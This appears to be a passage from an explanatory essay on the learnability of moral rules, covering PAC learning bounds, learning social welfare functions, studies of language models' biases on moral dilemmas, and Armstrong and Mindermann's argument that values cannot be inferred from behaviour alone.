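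Sterkenburg also describes a milder case, which Agarwal and colleagues found in 2020. Each of their rules condemns one or two acts, and whether it condemns the second depends on whether a certain program stops. No program can learn these rules if it has to choose one of them. But a program can learn to give nearly the right verdicts if it may choose any rule that condemns at most two acts, including rules that were not among the original candidates.

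Rules can also be computable but not learnable. Suppose there is no limit on the number of features, and any finite table of verdicts could be the correct rule. Each candidate rule is computable, but the set of candidates has infinite VC dimension, so no learner succeeds, even with unlimited computing power.

In practice the computation must also be fast, and Stenseke stresses that PAC learnability alone does not ensure this. Suppose an act is wrong if it fits either of two descriptions, each requiring some features and ruling out others. With 20 features, 971 examples are enough to identify a good pair. But Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that finding such a pair is NP-hard as the number of features grows. This obstacle disappears if the learner may express its rule in a different form.

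Stenseke also cites results about learning rules that add up weights. Such rules resemble W. D. Ross's theory that each duty counts for or against an act. If some set of weights fits all the examples, a program can find one in polynomial time. If the labels contain mistakes and no set of weights fits all the examples, finding the best weights is NP-hard.

### Learning how someone weighs people's interests

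A learner needs fewer examples if it knows the general form of the theory. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, considered a policy maker who compares plans by how they affect d people. They assume that she combines the people's utilities, u₁ to u_d, into a power mean. If everyone counts equally, this is

((u₁^p + … + u_d^p)/d)^(1/p).

The number p represents her attitude to inequality. If p = 1, she compares averages, as a utilitarian would. If p = 0, where the formula needs a separate definition, she compares the products of the utilities. As p falls towards minus infinity, she cares more about whoever is worst off.

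We can infer p from her choices. Suppose one plan gives two people 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 and 4. The plans are equally good at p = 1/2, since ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, so her p is above 1/2 if she prefers the unequal plan and below 1/2 if she prefers the equal one. If the unequal plan gives 16 and 1 instead, the plans are equally good at p = 0. So if she prefers 16 and 1 to 4 and 4, but prefers 4 and 4 to 9 and 1, her p is between 0 and 1/2.

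There are infinitely many values of p, so the formula for finite sets of rules doesn't apply, but Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is small. For 18 people it is at most 10, and for 100 million people at most 55. If the learner must also find out how much weight the policy maker gives each person, the number of comparisons it needs grows slightly faster than the number of people. If the policy maker answers wrongly at random three times in ten, the bound on the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about six.

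The guarantee is very conservative. For 18 people with known weights, it requires about 18 million comparisons to ensure, with 99% probability, that the error is at most five percentage points above the lowest possible. Pardeshi and colleagues also designed a practical algorithm and tested it in simulations based on a food charity, using an earlier project's estimates of how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued each of several hundred organizations that could receive a donation. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, generated noisy comparisons from them, and tested whether the algorithm could recover both. Its estimates were closer to the true values when it had more examples and less noise.

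The simulated policy maker used a power mean by design, so the test does not show that real policy makers use one. Pardeshi and colleagues also assume that the learner knows everyone's utilities, and they have no proof that the algorithm always finds the best fit. Their theory allows for mistakes that are random or concentrated on close calls, but people also make systematic mistakes, which more examples do not average out.

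### Language models on unfamiliar cases

PAC theory gives no useful guarantee for language models, even though they learn from far more examples than any of these learners. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, the formula for finite sets requires about 22 trillion labelled cases. Stenseke notes that nobody can rigorously explain why such models generalise as well as they do.

Testing a finished model is much easier than guaranteeing in advance that it will learn. A random sample of 10,000 cases is enough to estimate how often the model agrees with people to within 1.6 percentage points, with 99% probability. The model must not have seen these cases in training, which rules out the famous trolley problems.

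In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 people representative of the US population. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger preference for doing nothing when a moral rule conflicted with the better outcome.

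A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording of the questions. Unlike the people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so their advice could reverse depending on the wording. A model with this bias might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet. Both biases reappeared in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. A comparison of models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training was the likely cause.

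In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven language models more than 10,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge who is to blame. Each model was fairly consistent when it judged the same dilemma again, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's users.

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may do better. The experiments test whether a model has learned a rule close to people's present judgements. Disagreement with people shows that the rule is not close enough on these cases. The flips in a model's advice are a more basic failure, because a moral theory assigns one verdict to each situation. A model whose advice changes with morally irrelevant changes in wording is not applying any theory consistently. Neither study tests whether the people's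 judgements were right.

### Values or mistakes

Cheung and colleagues call the preference for doing nothing a bias, but many deontologists would consider it a principle, since they think harming someone is worse than failing to prevent the same harm. The answers alone don't show which description is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

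One model splits a person into a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation still can't work out her values from this alone, because for any set of values, some planner produces her behaviour. For example, one possible planner gives the same behaviour as hers whatever the values are.

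Suppose a nurse always treats the patient who shouts loudest. She may care about distress and respond to it well. She may care about medical urgency but mistake noise for a sign of it. Or she may want to leave the noisiest patients untreated but always do the opposite of what she wants. A program could predict her next choice perfectly without determining which explanation is true. But a machine built to help her would have to distinguish these explanations, because it would treat the loudest patient in the first case and the most urgent one in the second.

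It is natural to reply that the third explanation is absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program, does not exclude it. If we reverse both a person's values and the planner's response to them, her behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by only a few symbols. They also describe three degenerate explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

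- She has no values and simply behaves as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She values not doing what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a description of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a sensible explanation has to add much more, because it must specify how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation. Their results about the length of explanations assume a reasonable programming language.

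An adaptation of an earlier theorem shows that, whatever a machine does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some values compatible with the person's behaviour.

People nevertheless judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and did not learn them from observing behaviour alone. A machine would also need such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. Ku's program has some, since it favours interpretations on which a person's choices serve her preferences. It also uses information about processes in the brain, which may rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour, but someone still has to decide which of these processes count as values.

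Collecting moral judgements instead of choices doesn't avoid the problem, because a judgement also combines what someone cares about with how well they reason. If nine out of ten people who label a set of cases judge strangers more harshly than friends, a learner that fits their labels will too. Telling whether it has learned a moral principle or a prejudice requires an assumption beyond the labels.

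### Judgements that nobody has made

Idealized theories are also difficult to learn from examples, because nobody can collect the verdicts of a fully informed adviser, or of someone who has reflected for a thousand years. A learner can train only on judgements that people have actually made, so the PAC guarantee covers only further judgements of that kind.

A designer could train a program on more considered judgements. People could label each case once at first sight and again after a week of reading and discussion, and the program could learn to predict the second label. With enough examples, it might accurately predict people's judgements of similar cases after a week's reflection. It could also learn how judgements tend to change and extend the trend to longer reflection, but the result would be a guess, because it would have no examples of judgements made after more than a week.

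Suppose most people, after a week's reflection, move towards the rule that distance never reduces a duty to help, but after ten years would return to the rule that it always does. A program trained on how people's views change over a week will predict, with high confidence, that they settle on the first rule. More data of the same kind would increase that confidence without correcting the prediction.

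History offers a few examples of longer reflection, such as the change in attitudes to slavery, but not many. Even with 30 independent changes, a rule that was wrong in 5% of cases would have a 21% chance of fitting them all. Someone would also have to label which changes were improvements. If they used their present moral views to do this, the program would still be learning present judgements, in this case about past changes.
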